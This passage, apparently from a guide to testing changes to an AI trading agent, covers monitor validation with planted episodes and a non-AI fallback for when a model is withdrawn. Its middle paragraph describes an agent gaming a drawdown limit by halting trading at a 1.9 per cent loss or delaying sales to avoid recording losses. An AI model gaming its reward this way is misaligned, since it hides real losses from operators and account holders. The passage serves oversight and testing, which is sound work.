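| Monitor or threshold | The false-alarm and detection rates | Run the old and new versions on the same logs and planted episodes |

In the worked plan, changing "maximise return" to "maximise return while keeping the account's fall below 2 per cent" would change both the prompt and the reward. The agent might then stop trading when its account is down 1.9 per cent, or delay selling a position to avoid recording a loss. The analyst should plant episodes of both behaviours before approving the change.

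A provider may also withdraw the approved model at short notice, leaving the operator with no earlier version to restore. The plan therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a simple program that keeps the stop-losses in place and gradually reduces positions while a person supervises.
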